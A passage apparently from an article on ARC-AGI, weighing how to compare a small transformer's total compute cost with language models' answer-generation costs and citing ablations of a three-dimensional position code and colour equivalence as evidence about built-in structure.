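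Costs are just as hard to compare. The 67 cents covers all of the small transformer's computation, including training. Published costs per puzzle for language models cover only generating the answers, not pretraining. But pretraining also serves millions of other uses, so charging all of it to ARC-AGI would be unfair too.

Experiments that change one part of a model and keep its data the same are better evidence about built-in structure. In the small transformer, the three-dimensional position code accounted for 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. In Freinschlag and colleagues' comparison, treating colours alike accounted for 13. Both experiments used small models and few puzzles, the conditions in which a correct bias should help most. A laboratory could run the same kind of test on a frontier model by training two versions on identical data, but each run would cost far more.
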